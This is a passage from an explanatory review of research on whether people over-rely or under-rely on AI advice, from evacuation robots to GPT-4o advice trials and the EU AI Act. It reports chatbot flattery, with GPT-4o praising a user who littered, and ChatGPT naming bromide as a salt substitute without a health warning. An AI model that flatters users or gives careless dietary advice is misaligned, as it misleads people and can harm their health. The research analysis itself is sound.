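| 0.8 | 0.32 |

If people who feel comfortable with technology rate both the AI and themselves highly, their self-confidence hides much of the effect of trust on whether they follow the AI. Each person would still follow more if their trust rose and their self-confidence stayed the same. Chance variation in a few decisions would lower the observed correlations further.

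Researchers can also misread behaviour if they rely on trust ratings alone. Gardella and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which programmers with more experience of computer security used less AI-written code. Those programmers may have trusted the AI less, or been more confident that they could write secure code themselves.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking people, before each decision, to rate their trust in the AI and their confidence in themselves. If people weigh one against the other, trust should predict following much better among people with similar self-confidence. If trust still predicted almost nothing, even when mistakes had serious consequences and checking was hard, it would be more plausible that people follow any ready answer.

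## Is following too much or following too little the larger error?

People follow some wrong AI advice and reject some right advice. The best-known experiments and news stories are about following too much. Following too little gets less attention, partly because it is recorded less often. For example, a patient who ignores a chatbot's good advice and stays ill for another month is unlikely to become a case report.

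### The robot in the smoke

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a mock fire that Paul Robinette and colleagues staged for 42 volunteers, most of them students. A hidden researcher steered a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

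In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues report that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it perform badly. The researchers had expected those 13 people not to follow it. With a group that small, the true following rate among people who have seen the robot fail could be as low as about 75%, which would still be high.

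In smaller follow-up rounds, people doubted the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and Gizmodo reports that two of them squeezed past the furniture.

The dark room is better evidence of over-reliance than the main experiment, where the robot's advice wasn't clearly wrong. A back exit is a sensible choice if the fire might be near the front. Getting lost on the way to a meeting room is also weak evidence that a robot doesn't know where the exits are. Robinette and colleagues suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, lists explanations they also considered that don't require trust. Participants may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought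 they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

A later experiment found that people followed a robot much less. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people moved through an office on a computer screen. A robot led them to a meeting room by a roundabout route, and then an emergency began. The robot pointed toward one exit while a crowd ran the other way, toward an exit that was equally far away.

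| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| "Would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Each group had about 60 people, too few to show that the two weakest messages made any difference. But after the same kind of mistake, 100% of people followed the robot in a smoky building, and 12% did on a screen with a crowd going the other way. Neither figure shows how often people generally follow a robot that has failed.

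### Random advice about drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 558 people in two experiments with a simulated armed drone. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

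According to UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the researchers tried to make participants take the task seriously by first showing them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike.

| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
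| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final accuracy when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot agreed on half the trials and barely reduced accuracy on them, so final accuracy across all trials was roughly 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

This is better evidence of overtrust than the evacuation experiment, because Holbrook and colleagues also asked what people thought of the robot. In the second experiment, the robot's advice was worthless, yet participants rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. People who rated it as more intelligent changed their answers more often, as the trust view predicts, though they gave these ratings afterwards. Self-confidence also mattered. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence higher (66 out of 100 on average) than those who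 gave way (49).

Participants overtrusted the robot, but they had little chance to find out that it was faulty. Nobody told them whether they had been right, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible but programmed to process images. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have realised it was faulty because it disagreed so often, but someone who is only guessing should expect even a perfect adviser to disagree half the time.

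People don't defer to robots on every military question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following its advice blindly. People may trust a machine to recognise images but not to decide whose life matters more.

Participants in Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck's experiment (*Trust and reliance on AI*, 2024) had money at stake, which gave them more reason to resist bad advice. They still followed advice labelled as coming from an AI when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, often losing money and harming other people as a result. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) found that, among participants given AI guidance, those who felt more positive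 about AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in humans made no difference for participants given human guidance.

### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He soon began to hallucinate. For three months he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he bought online. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

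While looking for a way to remove chloride from his diet, the man had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", as the doctors put it. They had no access to his conversation and write that they will never know exactly what the chatbot told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It mentioned that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know.

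Later accounts are more definite than the case report, which leaves open whether ChatGPT recommended eating bromide or the man misapplied a fact about chemistry. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, for example, states that the chatbot suggested the swap. The man had studied nutrition and thought of the diet as a personal experiment, so confidence in his own judgement may have mattered as much as trust in the AI. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) notes that he distilled his own water, which might make a psychiatrist ask about earlier paranoid tendencies. The case shows that someone can come to serious harm after consulting a chatbot, but not how often that happens.

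### Personal advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people follow AI advice in everyday life. Most of the team works at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most of the 2,302 participants, recruited from a representative UK sample, spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

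Giving the model personal details about the participant raised the rate of following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Younger people and experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow it. Participants' stated intention to follow the advice, recorded right after the conversation, strongly predicted whether they later said they had followed it.

Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between the stakes of advice and whether people followed it. They used a language model to rate the stakes by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People followed even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. The severity of the problem mattered somewhat. People were most likely to follow advice on problems of middling severity and least likely, at 62%, on the most severe ones.

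The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the hobby conversations. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, and by the follow-up the two groups felt about the same. Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to start feeling better.

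Whether a following rate of 75% shows overtrust depends on how good the advice was. If GPT-4o tells someone with a persistent cough to see a doctor, they should follow that advice. Reviewers judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and a filter stopped those from reaching anyone, so the trial can't show whether people would have followed harmful advice. It also didn't establish which advice was right for each person, so its results can't separate justified following from over-reliance.

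High stakes are mainly a reason to check advice, and someone who asks a pharmacist before acting on a chatbot's suggestion still counts as having followed it. The weak link between stakes and following advice, which Luettgau and colleagues consider a possible sign of miscalibration, could therefore also appear when people check advice carefully.

The rate may also be too high because it relies on people's own reports. In Nayyar and colleagues' experiment with different messages, 47% of participants said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only about 31% ended up at its exit. The gap was much smaller in their second experiment, where the figures were 44% and about 40%. Some people in the UK trial may similarly have said they followed the advice when they only intended to, or when they had followed just one small suggestion out of many.

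### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described the opposite problem. According to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), they found that people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans. People are more forgiving when a human makes the same mistake, a pattern researchers call algorithm aversion. *Human aversion?* (2025) mentions two likely causes from later work: people overrate their own ability and want to stay in control.

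Aversion can affect behaviour as well as opinions. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* also cites a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues in which a chatbot sold as well as professional salespeople until it disclosed that it was a machine. Purchases then fell, even though the chatbot was just as skilled.

Logg and colleagues reported the reverse in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. People were more likely to follow the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025). People can favor a language model's advice in the same way. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) found that students trying to spot AI-generated fake news relied more on ChatGPT than on other students.

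Findings of algorithm aversion or appreciation don't show whether people follow AI too little or too much, because they compare an AI adviser with a human one. Over-reliance and under-reliance depend on whether the advice is right. For example, if the best weight on their advice is 0.8, people who give 0.3 to a human adviser and 0.5 to an equally good AI show algorithm appreciation but still follow the AI too little.

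Several meta-analyses have tried to explain why results differ. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes one by Jackson Lu and colleagues, which covered 163 studies and about 82,000 people. They found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need personal treatment, as in fraud detection. In those cases people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, and otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. The preference for AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour.

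*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. If one random person responded to an AI and another to a human, the person responding to the human would be more favourable only about 56% of the time. The paper also concludes that resistance to AI depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers measure it.

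One such difference is whether people have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people preferred human to AI advice when they had to decide whether to follow the advice, but had no clear preference when they were only judging it.

People in the UK trial received GPT-4o's advice on health and relationships, which are personal matters, but weren't offered a human adviser instead. Someone who prefers a doctor's advice to a chatbot's can still prefer the chatbot's advice to none, so these results don't necessarily mean that people in the trial would resist GPT-4o's advice.

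Experts are often more averse to algorithms than laypeople are, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*. This fits Wolczynski and colleagues' finding that self-described experts became less willing to accept an AI's sound financial advice. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments also rejected the AI's correct diagnoses more often than they accepted its wrong ones. But the doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI, so they had some reason to prefer their own answers.

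In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and also found both errors. People underused AI that would have helped them and over-relied on deficient AI. Which error does more harm depends largely on how good the AI is compared with the person.

### How the balance shifts as AI becomes more accurate

For someone who follows right and wrong advice at the same rate *f*, the accuracy formula reduces to a weighted average of the AI's accuracy *a* and their own accuracy *h*:

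accuracy = f·a + (1 − f)·h

The table shows how much it matters whether *a* is above or below *h*, for a reluctant and a willing follower who would each be right 70% of the time on their own.

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy if they follow 30% of advice | Accuracy if they follow 90% of advice | Effect of following more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 52% | −12 points |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | None |
| 80% | 73% | 79% | +6 points |
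| 95% | 77.5% | 92.5% | +15 points |

The drone simulation resembles the first row, because its advice was right half the time and participants were right about 70% of the time without it. Like other experiments that use deliberately wrong answers, it tests a situation in which following the advice must do harm. When an AI is right 95% of the time, people who are reluctant to follow it lose far more than people who follow it willingly.

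People are rarely as indiscriminate as this, but the same comparison determines how many chances they have to make each error. In a task with two possible answers, over-reliance can happen only when the person is right and the AI is wrong, and under-reliance only when the AI is right and the person is wrong. If their errors are independent, the shares of cases are:

chances to over-rely = (1 − a)h

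chances to under-rely = a(1 − h)

Chances to over-rely and chances to under-rely are equally common when the AI and the person are equally accurate. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 70% of the time, 100 decisions include seven chances to over-rely and 27 to under-rely.

The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. If people followed advice at the same rates and were as accurate without it, an AI that was right 80% of the time would lead to about 14 errors of under-reliance and about two of over-reliance in every 100 decisions. Under-reliance would be the more common error with any AI that was right more than about 39% of the time.

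The more common error doesn't always show whether someone should follow an AI more or less. A person who copies every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time makes only over-reliance errors. But if that person is right only 70% of the time alone, the table shows that they would get fewer answers right by following the AI less, unless they could tell which of its answers were wrong.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and better than either alone when the person was.

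This suggests that people lose accuracy by relying too little on an AI that is better than they are. Anyone who copies an AI every time matches its accuracy, so over-reliance alone can't take them below it. People who do worse than an AI whose answers they can see must be losing more by rejecting its right answers than they gain by rejecting its wrong ones. The argument applies less directly to the experiments in which people created something with AI. The meta-analysis also covers only studies published up to June 2023, and rejecting advice does more harm as models become more accurate than their users.

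### Rare errors with severe consequences

The accuracy formula counts every mistake equally, which is misleading if an AI makes few mistakes but some are disastrous. Suppose a nurse would get 2% of doses wrong alone and a dosing program gets 0.2% wrong. Following the program every time prevents nine-tenths of the errors. But if the program's errors are on average more than ten times as harmful as the nurse's, following it does more harm overall. In general, always following an AI does less harm than never following it only if:

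(1 − a) × average harm of an AI error < (1 − h) × average harm of a human error

This matters most when an AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't. The doctors in the bromide case thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would mention sodium bromide to a patient who wanted to replace salt. An AI's dietary advice could be better than most people's own guesses in nearly every conversation, and a few answers like that could still do serious harm.

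Experience is also a poor guide to rare errors. A program that gets 0.2% of doses wrong has a better than even chance of getting 300 in a row right. A nurse who sees those 300 correct doses may well conclude that the program never makes mistakes, though she can't rule out an error rate as high as 1%.

*The Development of Overtrust* simulates this problem with a pet-feeding robot. Participants imagined going on holiday and leaving their cat with the robot. Calling to check that a feeding had worked meant missing something more enjoyable, such as a jungle trip. The robot failed only after several successful feedings, so people who had stopped checking missed the failure. The study counts skipping the call as overtrust. But each success was a reason to trust the robot more, and skipping a check can be sensible when a failure would do little harm. Here the cat's life was at stake, so even a small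 chance of failure could justify the call.

People can guard against rare errors without rejecting most of an AI's advice. For example, a hospital might want its nurses to accept more of the AI's routine dose recommendations and to check every unusually large one.

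## Does changing people's trust change what they do?

If trust decides whether people follow an AI, lowering their trust should make them follow it less. In a hospital where nurses accept too many wrong doses recommended by an AI, lower trust would lead them to reject more of the wrong doses, but also more of the correct ones. It would be better if they could tell more easily which doses were wrong.

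Signal detection theory separates people's reluctance to follow advice (c) from their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′). The table shows what would happen if either rose by 0.5 in cases where Peters and Scharlau's participants first disagreed with the mock AI.

| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 35% | 26% |
| More reluctant to follow | 19% | 44% |
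| Better at telling right from wrong | 26% | 19% |

Reluctance swaps one error for the other, while better judgement reduces both.

### Instructions to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau ran experiments to test whether it helps to make people distrust an AI. They told all participants that the AI was good at the task but made some errors, and that they should use its advice. They also told one group that some errors would be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

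| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 34.8% | 34.3% |
| d′ for telling right advice from wrong | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Improvement in sorting images with advice | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The last row shows the paper's main measure, how much better participants became at telling the two kinds of image apart. The sceptical group improved less, mainly because correct advice helped them less. But the difference is tiny, the two estimates overlap, and the groups switched to the AI's answers equally often. The instruction helped in one of the four experiments and made no difference or did slight harm in the others.

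The two groups' trust ratings didn't clearly differ either. The experiment therefore shows that asking people once to be sceptical does little, but it doesn't show whether they would behave differently if they actually trusted the AI less.

Changes in the AI's accuracy provided a better test. Its advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, and then 90% again. According to the paper's abstract, trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, but the results, discussion and conclusion all report the opposite. So does a summary by TRR 318, the team's research centre at Paderborn University, which quotes Peters as saying that participants trusted the AI "less and less". A fall in trust is also much more plausible. However, the signs of the coefficients in the paper's tables match the abstract, so the size of the change is uncertain.

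When the AI's accuracy returned to 90%, trust did not recover, but performance returned to its earlier level. Participants also said they were using the advice as much as before. If lower trust had made them ignore more of the advice, they should have gained less from the improved AI.

This counts against the trust view, although the lasting drop in trust may have been too small to have a visible effect. People who trusted the AI more did switch to its answers more often (a correlation of 0.43). As with the invented nurses earlier, differences in trust between people can predict who follows an AI even if changing one person's trust has little effect on what that person does.

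### Warnings about errors and limits

Some warnings do change behaviour. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples by judging whether each sample had more dark or more light cells. They classified 60 samples with help from an AI that systematically made one type of error, then 25 more without the AI.

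In the first experiment, some of the 175 students were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. Those who heard about the errors followed less of the wrong advice. They also picked up less of the AI's bias, repeating its type of mistake less often when they later worked alone. Both descriptions give the same accuracy, so someone whose trust matched it would have reacted the same way to either.

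In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced the bias people picked up. In the third, people who had both the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

These results favour warnings partly because the task is easy. Most people can see which colour is more common, so they lose little by rejecting the AI's advice when it is right. Even a warning that made them reject all the AI's advice would have helped. On a task that people find hard, the same warning could lead them to give many more wrong answers.

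Vicente and Matute also describe experiments by Kim and Song in which people who knew an AI's accuracy trusted it less and accepted less of its advice than people who didn't. It made no difference whether the accuracy was given as an error rate or a success rate. Trust and following were both lower, as the trust view predicts, but the information could have affected each separately.

The timing of a warning may also matter. Peters and Scharlau point out that in one earlier study, a disclaimer shown before a conversation with a chatbot had no effect on people's attitudes to its answers, while in another, a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced over-reliance. A reminder is probably more useful when someone is about to accept an answer than much earlier.

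Companies can also explain when their systems are likely to fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. Each assessment came with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI.

Participants first received one of five introductions. One had no examples, another showed confident predictions, a third showed unconfident ones, and a fourth showed one of each. The fifth also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the AI's prediction a lot.

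Only the introduction about these limits reliably changed how people rated individual predictions, and only compared with the group that saw no examples. Scores on a 30-question scale of trust in the AI did not differ once the researchers accounted for differences between participants, such as their general tendency to trust AI. Someone might therefore become warier of particular answers without changing their overall opinion of a system, and a general trust questionnaire would not detect that change.

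Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between participants' trust and the AI's actual performance, and the introduction added about 3%.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of experience, because the AI's performance differed between the sets. If everyone rated their trust at 70 out of 100 whatever they saw, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would look perfectly calibrated and people whose AI was right 50% of the time would be 20 points out, although neither group had learned anything. The set of cases accounted for about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction for a further 5%.

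Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93). All of these measures were self-reports, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better understanding of the AI's limits would change what people do.

### Learning whether the AI was right

Participants in Ventura and colleagues' study did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They never learned the correct diagnoses, so they could only judge whether the AI's answers looked plausible. Holbrook and colleagues' drone operators also never learned the correct answers, and they overrated a robot that gave random advice.

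Feedback can change both how much people trust an AI and how often they follow it. In a study by Jones and colleagues, students trusted a chatbot less and followed it less often after seeing it fail. But from this kind of feedback, people mainly learn how often an AI is right. To tell its good answers from its bad ones, they also need to notice what its mistakes have in common.

Suppose a chatbot is right about grammar 95% of the time and about arithmetic 60% of the time, and a user without help is right 75% of the time on both. If half of the questions are about each subject, the chatbot is right 77.5% of the time overall. A user who knows only that figure should follow the chatbot every time, and will also be right 77.5% of the time. If the user keeps track of the chatbot's accuracy on each subject, they can follow it on grammar and do the arithmetic alone, which raises their accuracy to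 85%.

When errors have no such pattern, feedback helps less. Zonca and colleagues' participants learned the correct answer after every trial but still gave the best advisers too little weight. In Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiment, people who received feedback and money for correct answers became much better at telling right advice from wrong, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of this came from the feedback.

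### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is another way to protect them from wrong advice, and it doesn't require changing how much they trust the AI. It gives them something to compare the AI's answer with, and should counter the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found in *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026) that it can backfire. They showed 298 people the records of 15 university students and asked whether each student would graduate or drop out. Half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately. The other half answered first, then saw the prediction and could change their answers. Some people in each group also saw which parts of the record supported the prediction. The AI was wrong about four of the 15 students.

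People who decided before seeing the AI's prediction accepted more of its wrong predictions than people who saw the prediction immediately. Their odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high. If the people who saw it immediately accepted 50% of the wrong predictions, those who decided first would accept about 61%. People who decided first also agreed with the AI slightly more often overall, but that difference could be due to chance.

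Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who have already spent time on a decision are more open to a second opinion. Alternatively, the AI's answer may sometimes have confirmed a mistake people had already made, giving them less reason to look again. Both explanations need more evidence, because everyone saw the same four wrong predictions and the result may depend on the records of the students in those predictions. The participants also had nothing real at stake.

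Earlier studies mostly favoured having people decide before they see the AI's answer. Spillner and colleagues cite two. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, deciding first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, and it also lowered trust. In the other, veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often. The effect probably depends on the task and on how good people's first answers are.

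In the Bremen experiment, deciding before seeing the AI's prediction affected whether participants followed it, but had no overall effect on how much they said they trusted the AI. Among people who saw explanations, those who decided first rated their trust at 3.34 out of 5, compared with 3.09 for those who saw the prediction immediately. Without explanations, the order made almost no difference to trust. Participants who felt they knew more about university studies trusted the AI more, but they were no more likely to accept its wrong predictions. Across all participants, the correlation between trust and agreement with the AI was only 0.25.

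The result also complicates research that asks people for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice. If asking for that answer affects how often people follow the AI, the results of most experiments on AI advice may not apply to a workplace where the advice appears straight away.

| Intervention | Stated trust | Following | Telling right advice from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single instruction to be sceptical | No clear change | Almost no change | No clear change |
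| Information or warnings about errors | Lower in Kim and Song's experiments | Less frequent | Not established |
| Learning the correct answers | Lower after errors | Less frequent after errors | Better when combined with money |
| Deciding first | No overall change | Mixed results; more wrong advice accepted in Bremen | No improvement in Bremen |

Srinivasan and Thomason reduced both errors among people with very high or low trust by giving them reasons for or against an answer at the right moment, not by correcting their trust.

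### Uncertainty, warmth and flattery

How an AI communicates can also affect whether people trust it and follow its instructions. When a chatbot expresses uncertainty mainly about answers it gets wrong, the uncertainty can signal that a particular answer is wrong. Otherwise, it can work more like a general warning.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and expresses uncertainty about a fifth of its answers. People who disagree with it follow 70% of its confident answers and 30% of its uncertain ones.

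| Answers on which the AI is uncertain | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 62% | 62% |
| 10% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones | 66% | 46% |

People follow 62% of the advice overall in both rows, and their trust in the AI could be the same in both. But the uncertainty in the second row reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, because it gives people information about individual answers. An AI that hedged every answer would only make people more reluctant to follow its advice, and one that sounded sure of every answer would only make them more willing. Participants in Zonca and colleagues' study gave too much weight to confident advisers.

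Telling users how confident an AI is doesn't always help. Spillner and colleagues mention earlier studies in which confidence figures or explanations increased over-reliance or left trust unchanged. According to Ventura and colleagues, people often pay more attention to how accurate an AI appears during use than to its stated accuracy or confidence.

Flattery can raise trust without giving people any information about accuracy. The Decoder describes research by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, on how readily chatbots tell people that they behaved well. One person asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.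 Even the least flattering model approved of people's behaviour far more often than humans did.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a single flattering reply made people less willing to apologise. They were only reporting what they intended to do, and some might have apologised anyway. Participants also trusted the flattering models more and preferred them, but the extra trust may not be why they were less willing to apologise. Being told they were right could have made them see less need to, however much they trusted the model.

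Flattery can also do harm that doesn't count as over-reliance, because it makes people surer of the answer they already had. Suppose someone is 70% sure they were right in an argument, and an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees with them. They should now be about 90% sure (0.7 × 0.8 ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2)). If the adviser agrees with everyone, they should still be 70% sure. People who mistake flattery for independent agreement will become overconfident in their own answers, and measuring how often people switch answers won't reveal this because they never switch.

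Warmth may raise trust in a similar way, but it is hard to separate from flattery when a friendly chatbot also approves of what people do. In Maier and colleagues' charity experiment, people trusted the more affirming AI more than human advisers but didn't donate more after talking to it. Warmth may therefore do more to bring people back to a chatbot than to make them follow particular advice.

### Choosing an adviser

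People don't always prefer an adviser who agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people in the UK and US to choose between three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. They first measured each person's values with a questionnaire, then worked out which decision those values favoured.

For example, someone who puts family first might have to choose between a promotion and more time with their children. One adviser would tell them to turn down the promotion because being there matters to children. Another would also tell them to turn it down, but to stay free for a bigger offer later. The third would tell them to take it because the extra money is a way of caring for their children.

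| Adviser | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Same values, opposite decision | 40% |
| Same values, same decision | 31% |
| Different values, same decision | 29% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative that still respects what they care about. But only one of the three advisers recommended the opposite decision, so anyone who wanted to hear the other side had to choose it. The researchers also inferred people's preferred decisions from the questionnaire instead of asking for them, so some participants may have chosen the "opposite" adviser because they agreed with it. Still, 60% of choices went to an adviser that recommended the decision the participant's values favoured.

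When participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what each would recommend, the preference for the opposite decision disappeared. They also became less willing to use any adviser as its role grew. They refused all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The consulting and acting tasks were identical, so the difference between 12% and 38% can't be due to the subject matter.

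People can ignore an AI's advice, but if they let it act for them, they have to accept its mistakes. The same level of trust could therefore lead to different choices depending on whether the AI advises or acts, as the weighing view predicts. Park and colleagues recorded hypothetical choices between advisers, so their results don't show whether people would follow the advice of the one they picked.

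### Article 14 and the limits of awareness

The European Union's AI Act uses awareness as one safeguard against over-reliance. Article 14, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely automatically or too much on the systems' output. The article calls this tendency automation bias.

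The requirement does not apply yet. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and attributes the delay partly to late technical standards.

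Skitka's flight experiments came close to testing the requirement. Teaching students about automation bias helped, but they still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. Vicente and Matute's warnings also reduced the influence of a biased AI but did not eliminate it, and Peters and Scharlau's instruction had almost no effect. Awareness may help somewhat, but awareness alone is unlikely to make human oversight reliable.

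Besides awareness, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. But being able to override a wrong answer helps only if the overseer can recognise that it is wrong. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. Checking separately may be important, because giving Skitka's students a co-pilot did not significantly reduce the number of wrong instructions they obeyed.

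*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and neglects how design and working conditions cause automation bias. A nurse with 40 patients and no time to recalculate a dose suggested by an AI may accept a wrong one even if she knows about the bias. Her hospital could measure the problem by mixing cases with known answers into staff training and counting how often nurses accept wrong doses and reject correct ones.

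## How participants' trust affects the results of trials of AI assistance

Researchers measure how much AI improves people's work by randomly giving some participants access to an AI and comparing their results with those of participants who work without it. They call the difference uplift. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) calls this term a misnomer because some trials find no improvement.

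Random assignment makes the two groups in a trial comparable, but participants in one trial may still differ from those in another, or from the people who will eventually use the AI. If one trial recruits enthusiasts and another recruits sceptics, the same AI may seem much more useful in the first. This is the main argument for treating trust as a profile variable, a characteristic that researchers record so that readers can tell which kinds of user the results apply to.

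### The same AI with different uplift

When people follow a share *f* of an AI's advice whether or not it is right, their accuracy is an average of the AI's accuracy *a* and their own accuracy *h*, weighted by *f*. Subtracting *h* gives the uplift:

uplift = f(a − h)

The table shows the uplift for people who would be right half the time alone.

| Share of advice followed | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 40% of the time |
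|---|---|---|
| 90% | +27 points | −9 points |
| 30% | +9 points | −3 points |

If two trials differ only in their participants, and one finds 27 points and the other 9, someone comparing them might wrongly conclude that the second tested a worse AI.

If researchers can identify the two types of participant in advance, they can adjust a trial's result for a different population. Suppose three-quarters of the participants follow 90% of the advice and a quarter follow 30%. With the AI that is right 80% of the time, the average uplift is 22.5 points. In a hospital where those proportions are reversed, it would be 13.5 points.

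The same reasoning applies to trials that test whether AI could help people do harm. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that such studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they might use it in a few years. Participants who follow 30% of the advice and gain 9 points would gain 30 if they followed all of it, so their results are a poor guide to what a more trusting user could do.

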